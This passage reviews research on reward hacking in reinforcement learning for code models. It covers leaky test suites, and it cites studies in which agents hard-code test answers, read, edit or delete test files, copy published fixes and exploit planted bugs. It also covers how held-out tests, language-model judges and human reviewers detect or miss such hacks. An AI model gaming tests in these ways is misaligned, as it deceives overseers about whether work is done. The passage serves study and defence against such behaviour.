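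Suppose instead that the accepted wrong programs are all special-cased, make up 5% of all programs, and always pass. The false positive rate, J and the pass rate are the same as before, but a special-cased program now earns 1, the same as a correct program and 0.45 above the mean. Training removes the other wrong programs and keeps these, until every wrong program the policy still writes is one that passes. The false positive rate has then risen from 10% to 100%, J is zero, and the reward can't correct the remaining wrong programs.

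*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes a persistent false positive as "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task". Random errors average out with more training because the same program passes on one attempt and fails on another. A persistent error gives the program the same reward on every attempt, so more training does not remove its effect.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

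In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They used arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, instead of code so that they could always check the true answer. They deliberately added errors to a perfect checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four answers each.

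The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
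| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, although when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The systematic false negatives in the table also did little lasting damage, because the models could learn to avoid them. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

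Systematic false positives did much more harm. Under the checker that accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. All four answers to a problem then had the same reward and an advantage of zero, so training stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The models opened their answers with the word and then worked through the sum as usual, but their reward depended little on whether the sum was right.

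When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy collapsed. The models wrote something that looked like Python code and then made up its output, rather than just adding the word to a normal answer. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one made-up output was about −33.05. Training reinforced this whole behaviour, even though the reward was only for the word.

The initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. In another test, the checker accepted near misses only on one side of the true answer. This let half as many wrong answers pass, but the results were worse, probably because the models learned to aim too high or too low. The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

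The team also tried using the perfect checker on only some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step, and in most cases the models still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. They score each answer with the perfect checker, compute its advantage within its group, and take the average over the answers that contain the trigger:

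C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t.

Suppose three answers in a group of eight are correct, and two of the eight contain the trigger. C(t) is +1.29 if both answers with the trigger are correct, +0.26 if only one is, and −0.77 if neither is. A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the model's other answers.

They measured this for three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. They then trained one model for each of 51 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four examples show the range. The last column is the true accuracy at the end of training. With a clean checker, true accuracy reaches about 0.9.

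| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. The phrase "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared half as often, and the model learned to answer correctly without it.

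Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors. Gupta and Joshi multiply them and report that the loss of accuracy follows the product. A mathematical reason to expect this is that advantages average to zero within a group, which makes the product equal to the covariance between containing the phrase and having a high true advantage, a measure of how strongly the two go together.

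The covariance matters because of a result that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For any fixed property of a model's answers, it says that

change in the average of the property = covariance between the property and the factor by which training rescales each answer's probability.

If the property is correctness and the faulty reward makes answers with the phrase slightly more likely, accuracy changes roughly in proportion to the covariance between the phrase and correctness, which the product measures. A common phrase that goes with wrong answers lowers accuracy quickly. A rare one has less effect at first, so the model may learn to answer correctly before the phrase becomes common.

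This only describes the first steps of training, so the product predicts collapse better than it predicts the final score. "To the result" has the highest product in the table but still lowered the score by about 20 points, because training stalls once every answer contains the phrase. Of the two phrases with negative products, the one with the more negative product was the one where training collapsed.

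Reward can't reinforce a behaviour that the policy never produces. This follows from the equations of Rad and colleagues, and Soubki and colleagues confirmed it in a small simulated policy. Egashira and colleagues saw it in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training and had results similar to those with a clean checker.

The trigger also has to earn the reward reliably. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, although learning was much slower. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger. A correct answer always passed, so it earned more reward on average than the trigger did.

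### When a policy can special-case

A perfect checker would fail a special-cased program, so special-casing has a negative conditional advantage whenever the policy also writes correct programs for the task. This advantage is −1 if half of the policy's programs are correct, and zero if none are, because a perfect checker would then fail the whole group. No program is correct in the group where only a special-cased program passes the tests, so a perfect checker would neither encourage nor discourage special-casing there, but the test suite gives that program an advantage of +2.65.

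Special-casing the tested inputs probably starts out rare in a model trained on human code. If so, correct programs are more common on tasks that the policy can often solve, and they can crowd it out. On tasks that the policy almost never solves, few correct programs compete with it.

The word "python" earned the reward on every problem, but a table of answers for `is_even` is useless for Fibonacci numbers, so the comparison is limited. A procedure could still carry over from task to task, such as finding out what the tests expect and copying those answers into the program. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. To special-case the tests that often, a policy needs some knowledge of the tested inputs, which it can get in four ways.

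The simplest place for the policy to find the tests is the prompt. MBPP prints three tests there for each task, so the policy can copy both the inputs and the answers on its first attempt. The same procedure works on every task. Gupta and Joshi describe a related case, studied by Helff and colleagues, in which models given logic puzzles listed the labels of individual examples instead of finding a rule.

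A policy that works as an agent may also be able to read the tests from a file, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. If it opens the file before writing a program that passes, training can reinforce opening the file too, because that step was part of the attempt that earned the reward.

Failed attempts can also reveal tests. An error message such as "position 6: expected 8, got 6" contains a complete entry for a lookup table. If the policy gets several attempts and sees one failed test after each, it can add the entries one at a time, as the player does in the "evil coder" game. The students in Smith and colleagues' study saw only a count of passed tests, which reveals much less.

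The fourth way is repeated training on the same tasks. Even if the policy never sees a test, its parameters change according to which programs passed, and the same tasks recur on each pass through the dataset. Learning about the tests this way is slow, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per program. It is easier when the reward is the fraction of tests passed, because each correct guess raises the reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, a correct guess helps only if the program passes all the other tests. Egashira and colleagues ruled this out by using new problems at every step.

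Without any of these sources, the policy has to guess the test inputs. If three hidden tests each use a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, a lookup table with ten entries covers all three about once in a million attempts. Real suites are more predictable because test writers often include 0, 1 and the empty list. A policy might learn to take special care with such inputs, but that would often be correct anyway.

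The reward can still reinforce a shortcut or a bug that happens to pass. A program with one of these flaws always gets the same advantage as a correct program. The closest match in the arithmetic experiments is the checker that accepted near misses, since a program that works on ordinary inputs but fails on rare ones is also nearly right. That comparison suggests that the policy stops improving once most of its programs pass. Zhang examined this with real test suites for Python problems, where most of the wrong programs that earned a reward looked like genuine attempts to solve the problem.

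## Telling special-casing from an honest mistake

A wrong program that passes its tests may be a table of copied answers, a partial solution or an honest attempt with a bug, and each has a different remedy. Hiding the tests or changing their inputs makes it harder for a model to copy answers. If a partial solution handles only small inputs, the test suite needs large ones. Fixing a bug may take one more edge case in the tests, or a better model. A trainer who penalised all three as cheating would also discourage honest attempts at hard tasks.

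Test scores alone can't distinguish special-casing from an honest mistake. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) illustrates this with a clerical task in which an agent matches six orders with delivery records. The visible score is the share of orders on the agent's list that it has marked complete. In one scripted run, the agent works through all six orders but makes mistakes in three. In another, it processes three and marks all six complete. In a third, it processes three and removes the others from the list. All three runs have a visible score of 100% and a true score of 50%.

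Kezendirane distinguishes special-casing from an honest mistake by replaying each run, undoing the suspected trick and recomputing the score. Restoring the removed orders to the list lowers the suspect run's score to 50%, while the honest run's score stays at 100%. This method requires knowing the possible tricks in advance. For ordinary programs, researchers use less exact methods.

### The held-out gap

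Measuring the held-out gap takes only the finished program and two sets of tests, one visible and one held out. The usual warning sign in a single program is that it passes every visible test but fails at least one held-out test, as a bare lookup table normally will.

But the gap doesn't explain why a program failed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the whole gap as reward hacking, yet finds that deliberate exploits are rare and that most failures come from features that don't work together or from missed edge cases. Isomorphic perturbation testing, a variant for logic puzzles, renames the objects in the puzzle instead of adding new inputs.

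Special-casing can also occur without a gap. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by the model Qwen3-8B, using prompts that encouraged shortcuts. In 150 attempts, the program took a shortcut but still passed the held-out tests. Nearly all of these programs had extra clauses for the visible inputs alongside a routine that solved the other cases. Other programs attempt special-casing but fail even the visible tests. Jiang and colleagues therefore label whether a program attempts special-casing separately from whether it succeeds, arguing that training should discourage failed attempts too.

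### EvilGenie

*EvilGenie*, released in November 2025, compares held-out tests with other detection methods on the same programs. Its 154 problems come from the hard section of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each one, the agent gets a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent has ten minutes and can read, edit or run any of the files. When a test fails, the script prints the input and the expected answer. The developers hold out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

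They count it as reward hacking when a model hard-codes answers, reads them from the test file or alters the tests. They put heuristic programs, which are close to what earlier sections called shortcuts, in a separate category. Claude Code wrote one that tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. In a comment, it guessed that most large tests had that answer.

The developers tested three commercial agents running 2025 models: GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4 (May) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results cover the 145 clearly stated problems with consistent tests.

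| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Edited the tests before passing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the tests after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

On the other nine problems, the tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. One test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1), although any positive whole number in place of 20250126 would also be correct. An agent can hardly pass such a test without copying the expected answer. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

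The developers also ran other models in a common agent framework and report a hacking rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as the models solved more problems, but the developers warn that newer models may hack on harder tasks instead.

Held-out tests were a poor guide to which programs were hacks. On the 145 clear problems, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Only two had hard-coded answers, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each honest attempt failed only one held-out test, so the number of failures is some help in telling them from hacks.

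The gap between visible and held-out test results identified three of Claude Code's 30 heuristic programs and one of its three hard-coded programs. Three other heuristics passed every test, visible and held-out, because LiveCodeBench's tests covered the problem poorly, and a random split leaves the same cases untested in both halves. The remaining 24 heuristics failed visible tests. So did the other two hard-coded programs, because the agent had hard-coded only some of the answers.

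A language model judge did better. It received the problem statement and the final program, but not the tests, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, while GPT-5 missed no known hacks but raised one false alarm. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the comparison covers only 12 hacks among 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code. People reviewed the programs that a judge or another check had flagged and spot-checked some others, so a hack that no check flagged would probably be counted as legitimate.

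GPT-5 made more mistakes on the nine faulty problems, with two misses and two false alarms. In one miss, a test wrongly expected "3 0" for the input 27, and the program had a rule for perfect cubes that produced this answer. Without the tests, the rule looked like an honest error. In one false alarm, the program computed the right numbers and then special-cased the number of decimal places, which the tests required to match exactly.

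The remaining automatic check compares the test files before and after a run. It reliably detects changes to the files, but it can't detect a hard-coded program that leaves them unchanged. All six runs that changed the files came from Gemini CLI, and all six solutions were correct. In one, the agent edited the test script and removed its time limit. In the other five, it deleted the tests after passing them, apparently to tidy up.

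### Judges on longer and less familiar work

Contest programs are short and have a clear purpose, which makes them easier to judge. In January 2026, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian tested judges on longer work in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, averaging about 26 messages each, and 268 of the transcripts contain hacks, of 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

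The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several. These are F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms, averaged over hacked and benign transcripts. A judge that called all 517 transcripts benign would score about 33%. Comparing attempts is practical in GRPO, which already produces a group of programs for each task.

Judges were better at recognising special-casing and altered tests than at recognising subtler hacks, such as exploiting leaked information. The hacks they missed often got past them because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had been open about its weaknesses. They also dismissed degenerate code as poor engineering, even when given more explicit instructions. A model wrote the transcripts and was told to make the hacks subtle, so the scores may not carry over to hacks that arise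 in training.

Newer results look better, but they come from different test cases. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports results for four judges on 1,577 coding cases. Kimi K2.5 caught 87% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the other cases, while Qwen3-235B caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. But if only 2% of programs were hacks, about the rate at which Claude Code hard-coded answers in *EvilGenie*, nearly three-quarters of the programs Kimi K2.5 flagged would be honest.

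Kezendirane tested judges on honest failures, using 60 unscripted runs of the clerical task. Fourteen included an attempted hack, and 35 were honest failures. With one prompt, the small model Llama 3.1 8B caught 13 of the 14 hacks but also flagged 20 honest failures. With another, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four hacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the second prompt and the same evidence, caught nine hacks and flagged one honest failure. A simple rule that checked for the two known tricks caught all 14, with one false alarm.

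The rule didn't help with a trick it didn't cover, in which the agent raised its completion rate by adding orders and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, although it usually described the extra work correctly. Llama, given the full log of each run, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs, but it wrongly explained that the agent had removed orders. A judge's verdict and explanation therefore need separate checks. When Kezendirane added a structured list of what each action had changed, Llama also flagged 15 of the honest runs.

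A judge's verdict also depends on what the judge can read. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor used a model to review 731 full transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 attempting to fix bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The audit found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the published fix, usually from the web. A correct copied fix would pass held-out tests, and a judge who saw only the final code would have no record of where it came from.

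### Reading by people

People can consider the code, the tests and the history of a run together, but they are slow and don't always agree. In TRACE, the engineers' agreement on whether a transcript contained a hack was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers, helped by a language model, checked 305 of Jiang and colleagues' labels and agreed with 97% of them.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Programmers have good reasons to handle some inputs separately or to store answers that are slow to compute. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from unearned passes that merely reflect a weak test. It counts a pass as hacking when there is evidence that a specific forbidden method produced the reward.

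*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) turns a similar idea into an automatic rule. A program counts as a confirmed hack if it contains one of three known tricks, passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter run. The rule requires both a trick and a failure because the trick's code may never run and the stricter run may fail for unrelated reasons. This avoids many false alarms, but a correct program that contains a trick doesn't count as a hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts forbidden changes to the tests as hacking even when the answer is correct, so the two studies' hacking rates measure different things.

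### Planting the hack in advance

Another approach is to build the task so that software can recognise a hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026). They gave agents access to a simulated file system and planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the game's code. In Wordle, for example, the bug let a player enter a shorter word, which the game completed with the correct letters. The software recorded a hack whenever an agent opened the solution file or used the bug.

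Across 12 models, agents opened the solution file in 12.7% of runs and exploited a planted bug in 34.8%. Behaviour on one kind of hack didn't predict behaviour on another. GPT-5.4 never opened the file but used a bug in 28% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the file in 7.2% and used a bug in 8%. In separate experiments with five models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

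The method records exactly what an agent did, but the agent's intent may still be unclear. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. They argue that most hacks were deliberate, since models that hacked once nearly always did so again, and some wrote about breaking the rules before doing it. The method also misses any hack that uses a loophole nobody planted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 real coding tasks.

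A simpler design uses tests that contradict the task description. *Truthgate* (2026) takes its tasks from ImpossibleBench, where an agent can't pass legitimately, so every pass counts as cheating.

### One program under each instrument

Suppose the task is to decide whether a whole number is prime, and the visible tests use 1, 2, 9, 97 and 121. An agent writes a program that checks for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7. It fails on 121, which is 11 × 11, so the agent adds the third line below.

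```
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2: return False
    if n == 121: return False
    for d in (2, 3, 5, 7):
        if n % d == 0: return n == d
    return True
```

The program now passes all five tests but is still wrong on 62 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, including 143, which is 11 × 13.

| Instrument | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Held-out gap, with ten random numbers from 1 to 1,000 | No gap about 53% of the time |
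| Judge given the task and the code | Uncertain, because nothing identifies 121 as a test input |
| Judge also given the tests | Special-casing, because the line matches a test |
| Check for edited test files | Nothing to report |
| Person reading the whole transcript | Special-casing, because the agent added the line after the test failed |
| Planted solution file | Nothing to report, unless the agent opened it |

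If the agent had instead added 11 to the list of divisors, the program would have passed the same five tests without special-casing any of them. It would still be incomplete, giving wrong answers for 43 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. It would pass all of ten random held-out tests about 64% of the time, so those tests could hardly distinguish it from the special-cased version.

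## Training on weak tests the model cannot see

A model can't easily copy answers from tests it can't see, but a weak test suite still rewards code with shortcuts or bugs, such as an `is_prime` function that checks divisibility only by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11.

Evidence is mixed on how much training on weak tests harms a model. In July 2026, Zhang found almost no harm in three small models. Several other teams, working with larger models and mostly harder problems, got better models by training on stronger tests.

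### The same tasks with two sets of tests

Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, using different tests for the reward in each arm of the experiment. One arm used MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other used the extra tests in MBPP+, an expanded version from the EvalPlus project with about 105 per task. Both arms used GRPO, the same amount of compute and the same five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

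The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang then repeated the whole design with two models from other developers, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analyses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

Zhang evaluated the models on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval problems, with eight programs per task. Zhang used the extra tests to decide whether a program passed, regardless of which tests had been used to train the model.

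MBPP is an awkward choice for studying hidden tests, because its standard prompt includes the three original tests. But Zhang searched the false positives from all three models for signs of reward hacking and found none, so the results concern ordinary errors rather than special-casing of the tests.

The weak tests inflated the training score. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than models trained on the extra tests. On the held-out tasks, the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points from training on the original tests would be acceptable, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75.

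The 1.5-point margin was wide given how little either arm improved. Training raised the pass rate by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about two points overall, so a loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of the gain. The measured bound of 0.75 points is tighter, but a loss that large would still be about a third of the gain.

### Which wrong programs earned rewards

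Before training, Zhang checked which tasks had weak original tests. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran them all on both the original tests and the extra ones. A task's "leakiness" is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 40%.

This audit predicted the false positives in training well. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false positives among rewarded programs was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 tasks where the audit had found a leak, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of all false positives.

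Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because some of the extra tests are faulty. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. Its reference solution overwrites the longest run found so far, so the tests expect 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa", and 48 of the 102 extra tests expect wrong answers. Another task asks whether the brackets in an expression are balanced, and an extra test uses an empty expression, which the description doesn't cover. Of the 81 false positives on that task, 60 failed only this test.

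Zhang therefore checked all 2,821 false positives from the main model against written rules and judged 47.6% of them to be genuinely wrong. The uncertainty range is wide, 36% to 61%, because the false positives cluster in a few tasks. An earlier version of the rules gave 68.8%, and the figure fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. In the replication models, the share was 45.4% for DeepSeek and 62.8% for Llama, although Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

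About 15% of the main model's rewarded programs were false positives. If just under half of those were really wrong, roughly 7% of the rewards went to wrong code. This is a much smaller problem than the raw difference between the two test suites suggests, and it helps explain why the held-out scores were so close.

### Selection or exploitation

Zhang describes what happened as selection of existing errors rather than learned exploitation. In this account, the policy already made certain mistakes, and the weak tests let some of them through. Learned exploitation would mean that the policy learned which kinds of wrong program pass and wrote them more and more often.

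The models had an incentive to exploit the tests. In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. The figure was almost 14% for the other two models. In those groups, GRPO reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. On tasks where every passing program in the initial audit had been a false positive, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed results contained a program that also passed the extra tests.

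Even so, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives didn't grow during training. For the main model, it was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

Zhang then checked whether the untrained models already made these errors. On 11 tasks, the trained models' false positives repeatedly gave a characteristic wrong output. Zhang had the untrained models write new programs for these tasks and kept the ones that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, these programs gave the characteristic output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did. Two other ways of counting gave 7 and 10 tasks instead of 9.

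The models hadn't settled on a particular trick either. On the task with the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs Zhang judged wrong all differed from one another. Zhang also measured how likely the two replication models were to write given programs and found, after adjusting for length, that training had not raised the probability of false positives detectably more than that of correct programs.

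Because 400 steps may be too few for exploitation to develop, Zhang trained the two replication models in new 800-step runs, with three seeds per arm and a criterion for growth fixed in advance. None of the runs showed a reliable increase in the share of groups where only false positives passed. The DeepSeek runs had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were less sensitive, with about a 37% chance of detecting a rise of four points over the whole run.

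These runs used the same 250 tasks throughout. This repetition is one way a policy could learn about tests it never sees, but there was no sign of that. It might still happen with a larger model or a much longer run.

The selection account is limited because the reward could reinforce wrong programs and still leave the share of false positives constant. In Mroueh's analysis, training boosts right and wrong passing programs by the same factor, which would keep the share constant. More programs passed as training went on, so a constant share means that the models wrote more false positives in total. In the longer Llama runs, one estimate is that false positives rose by 0.155 points per 100 steps as a fraction of all programs, but another estimate is consistent with no change.

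The comparison with the untrained models has a similar limit, because it includes only programs that passed the weak tests. It shows that the models made the same kinds of mistake before training, but not how often they made them. Together, the results are good evidence against an exploit that grows with training, but weaker evidence that the reward did nothing to entrench the bugs.

### A possible cost on edge cases

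The small average difference may understate the harm on some tasks. Zhang's audit also covered the held-out tasks, and on 47 of them the untrained model sometimes wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those 47 tasks, the models trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher. On the other 81, there was almost no difference.

The models weren't trained on these tasks, so the tasks' own weak tests can't have caused the damage. A plausible explanation is that edge cases matter in these tasks, and that training with a stricter reward on other tasks teaches a model to handle edge cases more carefully.

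But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks account for 60% of the gap. Without them, the gap is no longer distinguishable from zero. Zhang also tried 106 other reasonable ways to choose which tasks to include. After correcting for these alternatives, the chance of seeing such a result with no real effect was between 9% and 39%, depending on the correction method. In the replications, the difference was positive but very uncertain for Llama and reversed for DeepSeek, where the models trained on the original tests were 1.39 points ahead.

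### Experiments where stronger tests helped

Three experiments on programming-contest problems found a clearer benefit. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO, an existing collection, and HardTests, the paper's own dataset. One run used the tests from TACO and the other used those from HardTests. In both, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test.

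The evaluation used 105 problems from LiveCodeBench. Before training, 38.5% of the model's programs were correct. Training on TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training on the new tests raised it to 39.4%. The difference was larger when the model had ten attempts at each problem: it solved 57.1% of the problems after training on TACO's tests and 64.8% after training on the new ones, or eight more problems.

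TACO's tests are very weak on hard problems. He and colleagues took programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and compared their test results with official verdicts. On the easiest problems, 96% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were correct. On the hardest, 18% were, compared with 56% of the programs that passed the new tests.

Many of the wrong programs are logically correct but too slow. Suppose the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program that walks each path separately is fast enough on most random trees, because their paths are short, but it takes far too long if the tree is one long chain. A test suite needs such a chain to catch the slow program, and random inputs almost never include one.

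*Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, also used TACO problems but trained four 7-billion-parameter models. Almost 40% of the problems in TACO had at most five tests, and more than a quarter had only one. Their system generated new tests and reduced them to about 20 per problem, choosing tests that caught deliberately varied wrong solutions. The paper reports a main gain of 3 to 5% over the models before training. Compared with training on TACO's original tests, the gain was about one point.

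The largest model in these experiments was Qwen3-32B. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained it on about 3,300 contest problems that it solved in some but not all of ten attempts. They compared several ways of producing tests, each with about 40 tests per problem. Their own method, RobustTests, writes tests to expose faults in nearly correct programs and then selects tests that catch different faults.

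A model trained with RobustTests scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4% for one trained with the tests that came with the dataset. But RobustTests also gave a little partial credit, while the other methods used pass-or-fail rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards for both, the scores were 67.8% and 65.4%, so the tests account for most of the gain.

The table gives the percentage of correct programs on LiveCodeBench for models trained with pass-or-fail rewards. The teams used different versions or subsets of the benchmark, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

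| Experiment | Model | Before training | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 18.7 | 20.1 |
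| Zhang, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | – | 65.4 | 67.8 |

Similar evidence comes from agents that fix bugs in real software. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 training tasks by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches from the issue description. On 5,351 tasks (30%), such a patch earned full reward. They then strengthened weak tests and trained a 4-billion-parameter model in controlled comparisons. The stronger tests lowered the model's scores on the training tasks but improved its results on held-out tasks. In Zhang's experiment, weak tests also inflated the training score, but strengthening them barely improved held-out results.

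### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be noise. The gains in the four comparisons by Ye and colleagues range from 0.6 to 1.4 points. I estimate from the spread between Zhang's five seeds that two runs would differ by more than 1.4 points about one time in ten even if the tests had no effect.

Noise varies across models and benchmarks, but it isn't unique to small models. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own solutions, it scored 34.0% after training on only wrong ones and 32.8% after training on a random mix of right and wrong ones. Including right solutions should hardly have lowered the score, so a difference of about a point on those 105 problems means little.

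Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because models trained with the stronger tests scored higher in all six rows of the table. The four 7-billion-parameter models also scored higher on the stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP when trained with the stronger tests. Still, the weaker tests accounted for between 67% and 92% of those four models' improvement on LiveCodeBench.

The answer probably depends largely on task difficulty. MBPP problems are short, and on most of them a small model writes enough correct programs for GRPO to reinforce those as well as the wrong ones that pass. On the hardest TACO problems, more than four out of five of the passing programs that He and colleagues checked were wrong, so GRPO has few correct programs to reinforce.

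Ye and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. On LiveCodeBench's medium problems, training on the stronger tests raised all four models' scores by 1.6 to 3.3 points. On easy problems, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.1. The results on hard problems don't fit as well, ranging from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.0, but the models solved fewer than 6% of those problems whichever tests they trained on.

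Easy tasks with weak tests can also stall training. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, and the average reward quickly approached 1. This left few differences in reward to learn from, and the model's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%. They attribute this to false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the tests, but problems that were too easy would have had the same effect. Removing easy problems and those with too few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and adding generated tests to the filtered set raised it to 19.4%. The second gain is better evidence that the tests mattered, because the first could have come from removing easy problems.

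TACO's tests also rejected 21% of the correct programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, while the HardTests suite rejected 8%. Some of the gain from the new tests may therefore come from rewarding correct programs that TACO's tests had rejected.

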